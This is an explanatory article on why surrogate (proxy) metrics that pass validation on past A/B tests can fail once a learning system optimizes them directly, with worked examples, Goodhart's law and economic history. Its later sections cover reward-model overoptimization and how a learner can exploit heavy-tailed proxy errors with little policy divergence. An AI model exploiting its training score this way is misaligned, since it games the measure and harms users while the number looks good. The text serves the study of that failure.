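# Why surrogates validated on past experiments break when a learner optimizes them directly

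## What a surrogate is and how past experiments are used to check it

A surrogate is a short-term measure used in place of an outcome that takes months or years to observe. Medical researchers judge some cancer treatments by tumour size because survival takes years to measure. Online services judge product changes by what users do in the first days or weeks because retention, the share of users who stay, is also slow to measure. A company can check a surrogate against its past experiments, and many surrogates pass. A surrogate that passed can still fail once engineers train a learning system to raise it, because the system may raise it in ways the past experiments did not include.

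### One week of data, six months to wait

Suppose a music service wants to know whether a new recommendation algorithm will keep more subscribers for six months. It runs an A/B test, randomly assigning each user to the new algorithm (the treatment) or the old one (the control). Because the assignment is random, the two groups differ systematically only in the algorithm, so any difference in their later behaviour beyond chance variation comes from the algorithm. The treatment effect on a measure is its average under the new algorithm minus its average under the old. If 80.4% of the treated users and 80.0% of the control group still subscribe after six months, the estimated treatment effect on retention is 0.4 percentage points. This is an estimate because another random split of the same users would have given a slightly different number.

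Most decisions can't wait six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. According to the report, platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts three days to three months. Its standard problem, which is close to the music service's, is to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months, given seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Richardson, Zito and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Google tries its idea on a small amount of traffic for one or two weeks. If the numbers look promising, a launch review decides whether every user gets it.

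Small effects are a problem as well as delay. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, points out that a subscription service can see who has cancelled by the end of a test, but that most product changes move retention too little for an everyday test to detect. If six-month retention is 80% and the new algorithm raises it by a tenth of a percentage point, the test needs about 2.5 million users in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Even a very large service has to divide its users among many tests.

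So the music service looks for a surrogate, which industry writers mostly call a "proxy metric". One candidate is hours of listening in the first week. Another is the number of songs a user marks as liked, since someone who likes a song presumably means to come back and hear it again. Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, uses this second example in *When Proxy Metrics Break*.

The service can also combine several such measures into a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term outcome computed from short-term ones. Write $Y$ for the long-term outcome, $S$ for the short-term measures and $X$ for what the service knew about the user before the test, such as country and earlier listening. The index is then

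$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x],$$

the average retention among users with characteristics $x$ whose first week looked like $s$. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, worked out when the treatment effect on this index equals the treatment effect on the long-term outcome itself. In the simplest, linear case the calculation is a weighted sum. Say that in the service's old records each extra hour of first-week listening goes with 0.4 points more retention, and each extra liked song with 0.1 points. If the new algorithm adds 0.2 hours and 0.3 liked songs per user, its predicted effect on retention is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11 points.

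A simpler option is the autosurrogate, the short-run value of the long-term outcome itself. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of a daily measure at Netflix to predict its 63-day average. The workshop participants whom Sigerson and colleagues gathered agreed that it is often hard to improve on an autosurrogate with a more elaborate surrogate. But some outcomes, such as the share of users active in a given month, have no obvious short-run version. Retention on a service with monthly renewals is also difficult, since a one-week test ends before many users have had to decide whether to renew.

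### The surrogacy assumption

Nothing guarantees that a change which raises the index by 0.11 points will raise retention by 0.11 points. The main condition is the surrogacy assumption, that an intervention affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogate. It goes back to the biostatistician Ross Prentice, who in 1989 was concerned with clinical trials. Prentice wanted a measure on which a test for "no treatment effect" would also be a valid test for no effect on the true endpoint, in the definition that *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogate methods in medicine, quotes. With $W$ for the group to which a user belongs, treatment or control, Athey and colleagues write the condition as

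$$Y \perp W \mid S, X,$$

which reads: $Y$ is independent of the treatment, given $S$ and the user's characteristics. Take two subscribers from the same country with the same listening history. In the first week of the test each listened for ten hours and liked four songs, one of them under the new algorithm and the other under the old. The assumption is that they are equally likely to be subscribers in six months. Whatever the new algorithm does for retention, it does by changing hours and likes.

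This can be false if the treatment affects the outcome directly, without going through $S$. For example, the new algorithm might play a narrow set of hits, which lifts listening in the first week but bores people by the third month. That boredom affects retention but doesn't show up in $S$.

A hidden common cause of listening and retention also breaks the assumption. Suppose people with more free time listen more and keep their subscriptions longer, and the new algorithm starts songs automatically, which adds two hours to everyone's weekly listening. A treated user who listens for ten hours would have listened for eight under the old algorithm, so they probably have less free time than a control user who listens for ten, and are less likely to stay. Retention therefore differs between the groups at the same value of $S$, even though the algorithm has no direct effect on retention.

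Athey and colleagues also need to assume what they call comparability, which means that the relation between $S$ and $Y$ is the same in the old data and the new experiment among users with the same characteristics. If this assumption fails, the service could learn a relation that was correct for last year's subscribers and apply it to people for whom it no longer holds.

With random assignment and both assumptions in place, the effect on the index equals the effect on the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme that ran at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and built the index from the other three. Using employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, they came close to the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of the direct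 estimate. They suggest that researchers build a library of such indices and record the studies in which each one worked.

Usually, the experiment lacks the long-term outcome and the old records lack the treatment, so the data cannot be used to refute the assumptions behind their result. Testing those assumptions requires at least a few experiments that run long enough to observe the treatment, the surrogate and the long-term outcome together.

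### Fitting across users and fitting across experiments

The weights in the music service's index came from old user records. To fit a surrogate observationally like this, the service takes last year's subscribers and regresses their six-month retention on what each of them did in one week. This is easy to do, and the service has millions of rows, but the free-time problem applies here too. Highly engaged users tend to stay longer whether or not raising engagement makes anyone stay, as Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. The correlation across users and the causal effect can even have opposite signs. For example, users who click more may also buy more, while changes that make a page more clickbaity reduce purchases (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024, *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*).

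The alternative is to fit the surrogate across the treatment effects of many past experiments. Each experiment is one observation, consisting of its effects on first-week listening and six-month retention, and the service estimates how the effects on retention vary with the effects on listening. Free time largely stops confounding this estimate, because random assignment balanced it between the groups. The workshop participants broadly preferred this approach where feasible, though two organisations that fit their surrogates across users reported that the effects on those surrogates closely tracked the long-term effects.

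An index with five components needs at least five long experiments, and in practice many more, but few platforms have a large collection of them. When experiments are small, chance differences between groups can also distort the results. If the treatment group contains a few more enthusiasts than the control group, both listening and retention will look better in that experiment, and the two effects will seem related even if the treatment did nothing. Bibaut and colleagues plotted 96 comparisons from Netflix and found a slope about 50% steeper when they cut each experiment to one million users than when they kept 15 million. They correct for this by estimating the noise and subtracting it.

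### What validation looks like

Validating a surrogate means checking that treatment effects on the surrogate predict effects on the long-term outcome, using past experiments in which the company measured both. The usual scatterplot has one point per experiment, with the effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the effect on the long-term outcome on the vertical axis. If the music service's points lie along a line with slope 0.4, a change that added an hour of listening typically added 0.4 points of retention. The worrying points are in the lower right corner, where listening rose and retention fell.

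A launch review wants to know something cruder, namely how often the surrogate would have led to the right decision. For that the service sorts each effect into clearly up, clearly down, or too small to distinguish from chance. Here are invented counts for 200 past experiments:

| | Retention up | No clear change | Retention down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate up** | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| **No clear change** | 9 | 125 | 8 |
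| **Surrogate down** | 0 | 14 | 20 |

If the service had launched every change that clearly raised the surrogate, it would have launched 24, of which 18 clearly raised retention. That share, 75%, is the rule's precision. The rule would have caught 18 of the 27 changes that clearly raised retention, so its recall is 67%. Richardson and colleagues also use what they call the proxy score. To calculate it, they take the number of experiments where both measures clearly moved in the same direction, subtract the number where they clearly moved in opposite directions, and divide by the number where the long-term outcome clearly moved. For this table, the score is (38 − 1) / 56, or 0.66.

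Real surrogates have done well on such counts. Richardson and colleagues fitted theirs on more than 300 experiments with a large recommendation system, then checked it on over 500 related experiments from the following six months, which is a fairer test than checking it on the data used to fit it. In 72% of the cases where the long-term outcome clearly moved, the surrogate had clearly moved too, compared with roughly 40% for the outcome's short-run value. They found no case of opposite signs in that set, and such cases made up less than 1% of experiments in other analyses. Across more than 200 Netflix tests, Zhang and colleagues found a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%.

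The specialists at the workshop likewise thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, and suspected that the published literature overstates how often this happens because reversals make better papers. They named exceptions, including changes to content quality and pricing. They also cautioned that getting the launch decision right is easier than getting the size of the effect right. A surrogate can lead to the correct launch decisions for years while overstating every gain by half.

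### Reading a test, choosing a winner, training a learner

Once a surrogate has passed, a company can use it to judge a single new experiment. For example, a team builds a feature to help people discover music, then checks the surrogate to see whether it worked. This assumes that the new experiment resembles the past ones. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) make the assumption explicit in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* by treating the effects in every experiment, old or new, as random draws from one common distribution. They admit that this is a strong assumption, but they found no significant evidence against it in the Google experiments they studied. It seems reasonable enough when the same teams keep trying the same kinds of ideas.

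A company can also use the surrogate to choose among many candidates. The music service might test twenty versions of its home page and launch whichever raises first-week listening most. The winner's measured gain is partly luck, so it tends to exceed the true gain, a bias known as the winner's curse. Chou and colleagues show that collecting more experiments of the same size does not remove this bias. They correct for it by picking the winner using some of the users in each experiment and measuring its effect on the long-term outcome using the rest.

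Finally, engineers can make the surrogate the training score of a learner, a system that adjusts its own behaviour to raise a number. A recommender of this kind has a policy, a rule for what to play to each user in each situation. It repeatedly plays songs, observes or predicts how much listening follows, and shifts the policy toward whatever scored higher. Nobody proposes the individual changes, and most go unreviewed. The search set, all the policies the learner could end up with, is vastly larger than any list of A/B tests, and the learner now uses the surrogate to select among them. The same is true of a chatbot trained to win its users' approval.

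This already happens with measures that came out of surrogate research. While building their surrogate, Richardson and colleagues found several signals that correlated with the long-term outcome but were too narrow to include. They put these signals directly into their machine-learning systems and credit them with several launches that improved users' long-term experience. They give no figures on whether the signals still predicted the long-term outcome after the systems began raising them.

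## Why the check does not cover changes chosen to raise the surrogate

The music service's check against 200 past experiments measures the surrogate's average error on those experiments. Product teams designed them, mostly to test changes they expected listeners to like. A learner trained to raise the surrogate moves toward the highest-scoring part of the search set instead of drawing its changes from that collection. The effect on retention then depends on the surrogate's error in that part of the search set.

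### From the average error to the error at the top

Write $Y(\pi)$ for the long-term outcome under a policy $\pi$, and $\hat Y(\pi)$ for the prediction of it from the surrogate, in the same units. Suppose the prediction is off by at most $e$, in either direction, on every policy in the search set. Call the policy with the highest prediction $\hat\pi$ and the policy that is really best $\pi^*$. Then

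$$Y(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat Y(\hat\pi) - e \;\ge\; \hat Y(\pi^*) - e \;\ge\; Y(\pi^*) - 2e.$$

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher prediction than $\hat\pi$. So a learner that maximizes the surrogate ends up at most $2e$ below the best policy. The factor of two arises because the surrogate can underestimate the best policy and overestimate another at the same time. For example, if $e$ is 0.3 points of retention, the best policy might add 1.0 point but be predicted to add 0.7, while another adds 0.41 and is predicted to add 0.71. The learner then chooses the second policy and loses 0.59 points.

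To use this guarantee, the company would need to know $e$, the largest error anywhere in the search set, but validation gives only an average error over the tested interventions. The surrogate could be exactly right on all 200 experiments, producing a perfect scatterplot, and still be ten points wrong on a policy nobody had tried.

The average error across past interventions limits the learner's error if the learner mostly makes kinds of changes that past teams made often. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error across past interventions, and let $w$ be how many times more often the learner makes a given kind of change than past teams did. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learner's average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$, the coverage coefficient, is the average of $w$ over the changes the learner makes. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 points and the learner settles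 on a kind of change that made up one in 10,000 past changes. Then $C$ is 10,000 and the limit is 10 points, which is too loose to be useful. If past teams never made that kind of change, the past error sets no limit.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that no selection method can fully get around this in a related problem, where a language model drafts several answers and a reward model, a learned predictor of answer quality, helps choose among them. The paper proves that for any selection method, there are cases in which the unavoidable loss depends on coverage as well as on the reward model's average error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) works out the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation under a reference policy. The correlation places no constraint on the true reward for actions that the reference policy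 never takes.

A low correlation doesn't show that optimizing the surrogate will fail, either. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a lower bound on the true reward of a policy trained on a correlated stand-in. It shows that, however weak the correlation, there is some environment in which the bound is positive and maximizing the bound leads to the best policy under the true reward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes a correlation in reference data from the claim that maximizing one quantity maximizes the other, and adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimization.

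### A bigger like button, worked through

Suppose the surrogate is the number of liked songs. A change can raise it by offering better music or by prompting people to like more songs, for instance with a bigger like button. Let $v$ be the rise from better music and $p$ the rise from prompting. The surrogate goes up by $v + p$, but retention changes by $v - 0.5p$, because prompting annoys people a little and fills their libraries with songs they don't much care for.

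In past tests $v$ varied with a standard deviation of 1, and $p$ with a standard deviation of only 0.2, since teams spent most of their effort on the music. The two varied independently. The slope of the line through the past tests is then the covariance of the two effects divided by the variance of the effect on the surrogate:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1 - 0.5 \times 0.04}{1 + 0.04} = \frac{0.98}{1.04} \approx 0.94,$$

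and the correlation is $0.98/\sqrt{1.04 \times 1.01} \approx 0.96$. Most companies would be delighted with a surrogate like this.

Now a learner maximizes $v + p$. Its effort is limited, so let its options satisfy $v^2 + p^2/4 = 1$. Putting all its effort into better music gives $v = 1$, and putting it all into prompting gives $p = 2$, because prompting takes less effort. The surrogate is highest where a little extra effort on either one would raise it by the same amount, at $v = 1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ and $p = 4/\sqrt5 \approx 1.79$. The surrogate rises by 2.24, and multiplying by the slope gives a predicted gain in retention of 2.11. Retention actually changes by $0.45 - 0.89$, or about −0.45. If the learner had put all its effort into better music, retention would have risen by 1.

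A rise of 2.24 in the surrogate would not have looked strange. If past effects followed a normal distribution, about three of the 200 experiments had a rise that large. But the amount of prompting behind it is nine standard deviations from the usual amount. A company that monitors only the surrogate would miss this and see a very good result of a familiar size.

Could the company have found out earlier? In each past test, it observed the total rise in likes and the change in retention, but it did not separate the rise into $v$ and $p$. The table shows what those tests would have looked like if prompting had affected retention differently, and what would have happened to the learner's choice in each case.

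| Effect on retention of one unit of prompting | Slope in past tests | Correlation in past tests | Predicted gain | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (as good as real value) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.24 | +2.24 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2.15 | +0.45 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 2.11 | −0.45 |
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.06 | −1.34 |

Prompting accounted for only 4% of the variance of the surrogate in past tests, so it barely changes the slope. Real retention effects are also measured with noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the effects of real value, then 200 tests give a slope with a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large for the company to distinguish 0.94 from 1.00. It would need around 2,500 long tests to do so reliably (with 80% power at the 5% level). Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms have the same difficulty in practice, with so few long experiments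 that their validations often lack the power to detect violations of the key assumptions.

Suppose someone had recorded the amount of prompting in every test. With the same noise, the coefficient on $p$ would have a standard error of 0.35, and a typical 95% interval would run from −1.2 to 0.2. They could then suspect that prompting is worth less than better music, but they could not know that it does harm. They would also have had to guess that prompting was what they needed to record. A learner that adjusts thousands of details may find an easy way of raising the score that nobody has identified.

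The outcome depends largely on how much effort prompting takes. Suppose the effort that produces one unit of real value could instead produce $k$ units of prompting. The learner's choice harms retention once $k$ exceeds $\sqrt2$, about 1.4. At $k = 1$, retention still rises, but by 0.35 rather than the predicted 1.33. At $k = 0.2$, where the learner's options have the same proportions as the variation in past tests, the predicted and actual gains are both 0.96. The coefficient on prompting is −0.5 throughout, so the surrogate's flaw is always present, but it does damage when the learner can easily make changes that past teams seldom made.

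### Better surrogate, worse outcome

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when an intervention raises the surrogate but lowers the long-term outcome, even though the two are positively related. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives a causal definition, in which the treatment has a positive average effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive average effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative average effect on the outcome.

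The best-known example is a trial of heart drugs, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are at greater risk of sudden death, so drugs that suppress the extra beats seemed likely to prevent deaths. The investigators randomized only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate was sure to respond in nearly everyone who took them. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* reports that after ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, against 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The investigators had stopped both arms in 1989 and could not say what mechanism caused the extra deaths.

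The drugs evidently did something to patients apart from suppressing extra beats. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on surrogates in medicine, explains that such a direct effect matters most when a drug's toxicity grows in proportion to its benefit. A larger improvement in the surrogate may then bring no survival gain, though it can still go with longer survival if toxicity is unrelated to how well the drug works on the surrogate. Raising the dose for a larger effect on the surrogate increases both the benefit and the toxicity.

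A bad record, like a good one, does not extend to untested cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors went on to avoid flecainide in many kinds of heart disease that the trial had never covered. The trial's patients were 6 days to 2 years past a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, so its results do not show that the drug harms a different group.

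When the workshop participants said that sign reversals are rare online, they were talking about experiments that people had proposed and thought worth running. Their view is consistent with the worked example, in which past tests had almost no prompting and the learner's choice was mostly prompting.

### Raising the surrogate by a path that bypasses the outcome

Enlarging the like button is a simple example of how a surrogate can fail. In past tests, likes rose because people had found music they wanted to hear again, and that music also kept them subscribed. A bigger button raises likes without helping people find such music. Few past changes raised likes this way, so the relationship between likes and subscriptions seen in those tests no longer holds.

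In a post about Spotify, Schultzberg writes that teams in real experiments shipped changes that raised the surrogate by 20%, and that the long-term metric later turned out to have barely moved. The post does not name the surrogate in those experiments or give their data. The bigger like button, the "nudge" animation, the library cluttered with unloved songs and the possible fall in retention are all hypothetical. In the real experiments, the surrogate stopped predicting long-term gains but did not start predicting losses. People, not a learner, chose the changes, which suggests that this kind of failure does not require unusual search power.

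One participant in the workshop described a similar trap, which Sigerson and colleagues record under the name "metric gaming". A team finds that engagement at 7 days correlates with engagement at 60 days in a class of past experiments, so it tries to raise 7-day engagement by sending a notification every seven days. The example is hypothetical, and the report has no data on it. If engagement means opening the app on a given day, a reminder on day 7 raises the surrogate directly, but no reminder arrives on day 60, because the nearest ones come on days 56 and 63. In the earlier experiments, people came back on day 7 because the product had improved, and it was still better on day 60.

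The participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only among experiments of the same class. A surrogate index fitted on notification experiments could badly mislead a team that changes the ranking, and one fitted on old notification experiments can go out of date as teams send different kinds of notifications. At least one participant disagreed, and thought broader measures can carry over from one class to another. The report reconciles the two views by grouping experiments that affect the same mechanisms, whatever part of the product they alter. This is sensible, but the team still has to decide what the mechanisms are. That may be manageable in a launch review, because decision-makers, the participants noted, often know how a new experiment differs from earlier ones and can adjust the estimate. But a learner's changes come without a proposal that reviewers could use to make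 that adjustment.

### Going beyond the tested range

A surrogate can also fail when every like is genuine. Suppose that $x$ extra liked songs per user change retention by $0.1x - 0.005x^2$ points. The first few songs give people something to come back to, but as the library grows, additional songs help less and eventually get in the way. If past tests never added more than two liked songs, the largest true effect among them is 0.18 points. A straight line with slope 0.1 predicts 0.20, which is too close for anyone to notice the difference. For a recommender that adds 30 liked songs, the same line predicts a gain of 3 points, but retention falls by 1.5.

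Schultzberg raises this possibility too, again as a hypothetical in which likes improve retention until a user has a few hundred liked songs and make no difference afterwards. This problem is separate from prompting, since a company would still have it even if it made sure all its likes were sincere.

The way companies run experiments tends to narrow the range of effects used to fit the surrogate. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early if its effect is very large, good or bad. The experiments that run long enough to measure the long-term outcome therefore mostly have modest effects, and some new short-run effects fall far outside that range. Because teams stop obviously bad changes soonest, companies have more evidence about gains than about losses and must assume that the surrogate is equally good for both.

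*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, uses the term "extremal Goodhart" for optimization that leaves the range in which a correlation holds. It is one of four mechanisms in a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Of the others, "causal" and "adversarial" correspond roughly to bypassing the outcome and to people's reactions, and "regressional" is selection on random error. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. In the quadratic example, a careful analyst with many tests could detect some curvature. If the decline began abruptly at 20 songs, no number of tests below 20 would reveal it.

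### When people respond to the rule

The argument so far assumes that users and musicians behave the same way whatever the recommender optimizes. In practice, some of them will find out what it optimizes and change their behavior. If a recommender promotes songs with many likes, artists will ask their fans for likes. This changes the relation between the surrogate and the outcome, because a like is then weaker evidence that someone enjoyed the song.

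*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) illustrates the difference with a classroom example. Students who sit near the front tend to get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the relation will probably disappear, though no student has tried to exploit anything. Like the team with the bigger button, the teacher has intervened on a measure that did not cause the outcome. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade depends on where a student sits, students have a reason to change what they do. They will compete for the front row, and grades will become a worse measure of learning.

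*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) makes the corresponding distinction in statistical terms. Under "covariate shift", the inputs are distributed differently from those in the training data. Under manipulation, the distribution of the outcome given the inputs changes because somebody acts on the estimated relation. More data from before the change can help with covariate shift by filling in thinly covered regions, but it can't help with manipulation because the new relation didn't exist yet.

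A small A/B test may miss this as well, because few artists will adapt to a ranking rule that applies to 1% of listeners for two weeks. They adapt after launch, when the rule applies to everyone and adapting is profitable.

Economists met this problem after central banks began, in the early 1970s, to target the quantity of money as an intermediate step toward controlling inflation. Of the several ways to measure money, each bank picked the one that had so far had the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical relation, however steady it has been, tends to break down when the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's own encyclopedia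 entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The version people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

A Bank of England paper of 1972 concluded that equations for the demand for money fitted the past well enough to guide policy. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche fitted similar equations to data from 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. The equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them by more than twice its standard error. For narrow money, only two errors were that large. Between the two periods, the Bank had lifted its ceilings on lending, and the clearing banks had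 given up their agreements on interest rates. Banks started to bid for large deposits from companies, and companies held more money in that form in response. Hacche accepted that faulty equations might explain some of the error, but thought the change in behaviour was particularly important.

Robert Lucas gave the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976. Economists at the time used the same large statistical models of the economy to forecast the next few quarters and to compare government policies. Lucas accepted that the forecasts were good but argued that this was no evidence about the comparisons. The models' equations summarize how people decide what to buy, invest and charge. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which a new policy changes. Consumer spending is one of Lucas's examples, because people spend according to the income they think will last. An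 economist who fits spending to income in ordinary years, when a rise in income is often lasting, will overestimate how much people spend out of a tax rebate announced as a one-off.

Lucas argued that even if economists had estimated the old relation perfectly, the true relation would be different after the policy. Goodhart thought that his law contained the core of Lucas's critique but was somewhat more general, because authorities change their behaviour too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so.

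### A surrogate that carries the whole effect

There is a serious objection to all this. If more liked songs really do cause people to stay, and if every available change affects retention only by changing likes, then the service should raise likes as much as it can. Schultzberg concedes the point. It follows from the bound as well. Suppose that the same increasing function turns the surrogate into the outcome for every policy in the search set. Then the policy with the highest surrogate is also the policy with the best outcome, and the service loses nothing. The surrogate need not even predict the size of the gain, as long as it puts the best policy first. (The researchers who used a surrogate index to target discounts at *The Boston Globe* have a formal result for policies learned in this way.)

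The objection depends on a condition much stronger than passing validation. The condition has to hold for every policy the learner can reach, including those nobody has imagined. In the worked example, a like given because the button was in the way would have to be worth as much as a like for a song the listener loves. The outcome also has to keep rising with the surrogate over the whole range the learner reaches, and this relation has to hold after users and artists react to the policy. Schultzberg thinks companies can rarely be certain enough of this. Even the first step, showing that likes increase retention rather than merely correlate with it, is hard.

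Even when a change affects the outcome only through the surrogate, the surrogate can predict the wrong sign if people differ in how they respond to it. Suppose an extra hour of listening raises retention by 1 point among casual listeners, who are 80% of users, and lowers it by 3 points among the rest, who are close to burnout. On average, an extra hour raises retention by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Now a new algorithm adds two hours for those close to burnout and nothing for anyone else. Average listening rises by 0.4 hours, but average retention falls by 1.2 points, even though the algorithm affects retention only through listening. The service could avoid this error by predicting separately for the two groups, but only if its records distinguish them. A learner that personalizes can end up adding listening mainly for people close to burnout without any such records, if they happen to be the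 easiest to keep listening.

The objection is strongest when the learner has few actions available. A recommender that only chooses songs can't enlarge the like button or send reminders, so it can't cause those failures. The objection also has some force for an autosurrogate that forms part of the outcome. If the outcome is average daily use over 63 days and the surrogate is the average over the first 14, then raising the surrogate by one hour a day adds 14/63, or about 0.22 hours a day, to the outcome, provided that use on the later days doesn't change. But a change that wears people out can reduce total use over the remaining 49 days by more than it added in the first 14.

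*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes replacing the usual question about correlation. Its model is the Watt governor, which adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. According to the abstract, optimizing a surrogate is similarly useful only as long as each proposed improvement in the surrogate matches an improvement in the target. For the music service, this means checking whether the next increase in likes, obtained the way the learner now obtains it, still increases retention, which requires data from after the learner started.

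## Experiments on what happens as optimization gets stronger

Researchers can avoid waiting months for retention figures by choosing a target they can compute, such as the score of a fixed computer model. They then measure both the surrogate and the target throughout optimization, so they can see when further optimization stops improving the target.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Random error alone produces the winner's curse. Suppose the true value of each candidate follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surrogate adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its correlation with the true value is 0.89. A candidate with surrogate score $s$ then has an expected true value of

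$$E[V \mid S=s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})} = \frac{s}{1.25} = 0.8s,$$

a special case of a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove. If a company picks the best of 100 candidates by surrogate score, the winner scores 2.80 on average and has a true value of 2.24. With 10,000 candidates the figures are 4.31 and 3.44. The score is always 25% too high, but the company still gains by searching more widely.

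Suppose instead that a logging fault affects one candidate in 1,000, adding 15.8 points to its score or subtracting 15.8 with equal probability, and that all other scores are exactly right. The error now has a different shape, but its variance is still 0.25 and the correlation is still 0.89.

| Candidates | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
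| 100 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 2.02 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 1.10 |

Among 10,000 candidates, about five have the 15.8-point bonus, and one of them almost always wins, so the company gets the best of about five candidates instead of the best of 10,000. With a million candidates, the true value would rise again, to about 3, because hundreds would have the same bonus and the best of those would win.

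That recovery depends on the error having a maximum. A heavy-tailed error has no maximum, and the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of candidates scoring above a threshold eventually returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

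A very high correlation doesn't prevent the first outcome. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) plot a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a measure whose correlation with it exceeds 0.9999. The measure's error follows a heavy-tailed power law. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises, then drops back to 0.5, its value without selection. For errors like these, they suggest that selecting a smaller fraction of the candidates than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is the top 14%.

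Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, name the possible outcomes. In the benign case, the surrogate stops distinguishing among the top candidates, but stricter selection still raises the goal toward its maximum. Normally distributed errors have this effect, even if they are correlated with the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level lower than its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

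In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of the strong case, the goal is never negative, and worse candidates tend to have larger errors. Among candidates whose error exceeds a high threshold $m$, the average goal is proportional to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. With $b=4$, doubling the threshold divides the average goal by eight. A lighter tail therefore makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of what one would expect when the error is independent of the goal. In another of their examples, the goal falls without limit although the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so a company that checked only the error's average and spread would miss the problem.

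### Measuring optimization pressure

The number of candidates measures optimization pressure when a company chooses from a list. For a learner that changes its own behaviour, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its starting policy $\pi_0$ and its current policy $\pi$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The ratio inside the logarithm is how many times more often the learner now produces an output $y$ than before. The coverage coefficient averages these ratios, and the KL divergence, measured in nats, averages their logarithms. Choosing the best of $n$ outputs gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 nats for 100 outputs and 8.2 nats for 10,000.

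A learner can exploit the surrogate's errors while diverging very little from its starting policy. Suppose the surrogate overrates one in a trillion of the starting policy's answers by more than 10,000 points, and the learner comes to give such answers one time in a thousand. Its average score rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. The other 999 answers in every thousand are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily small divergence.

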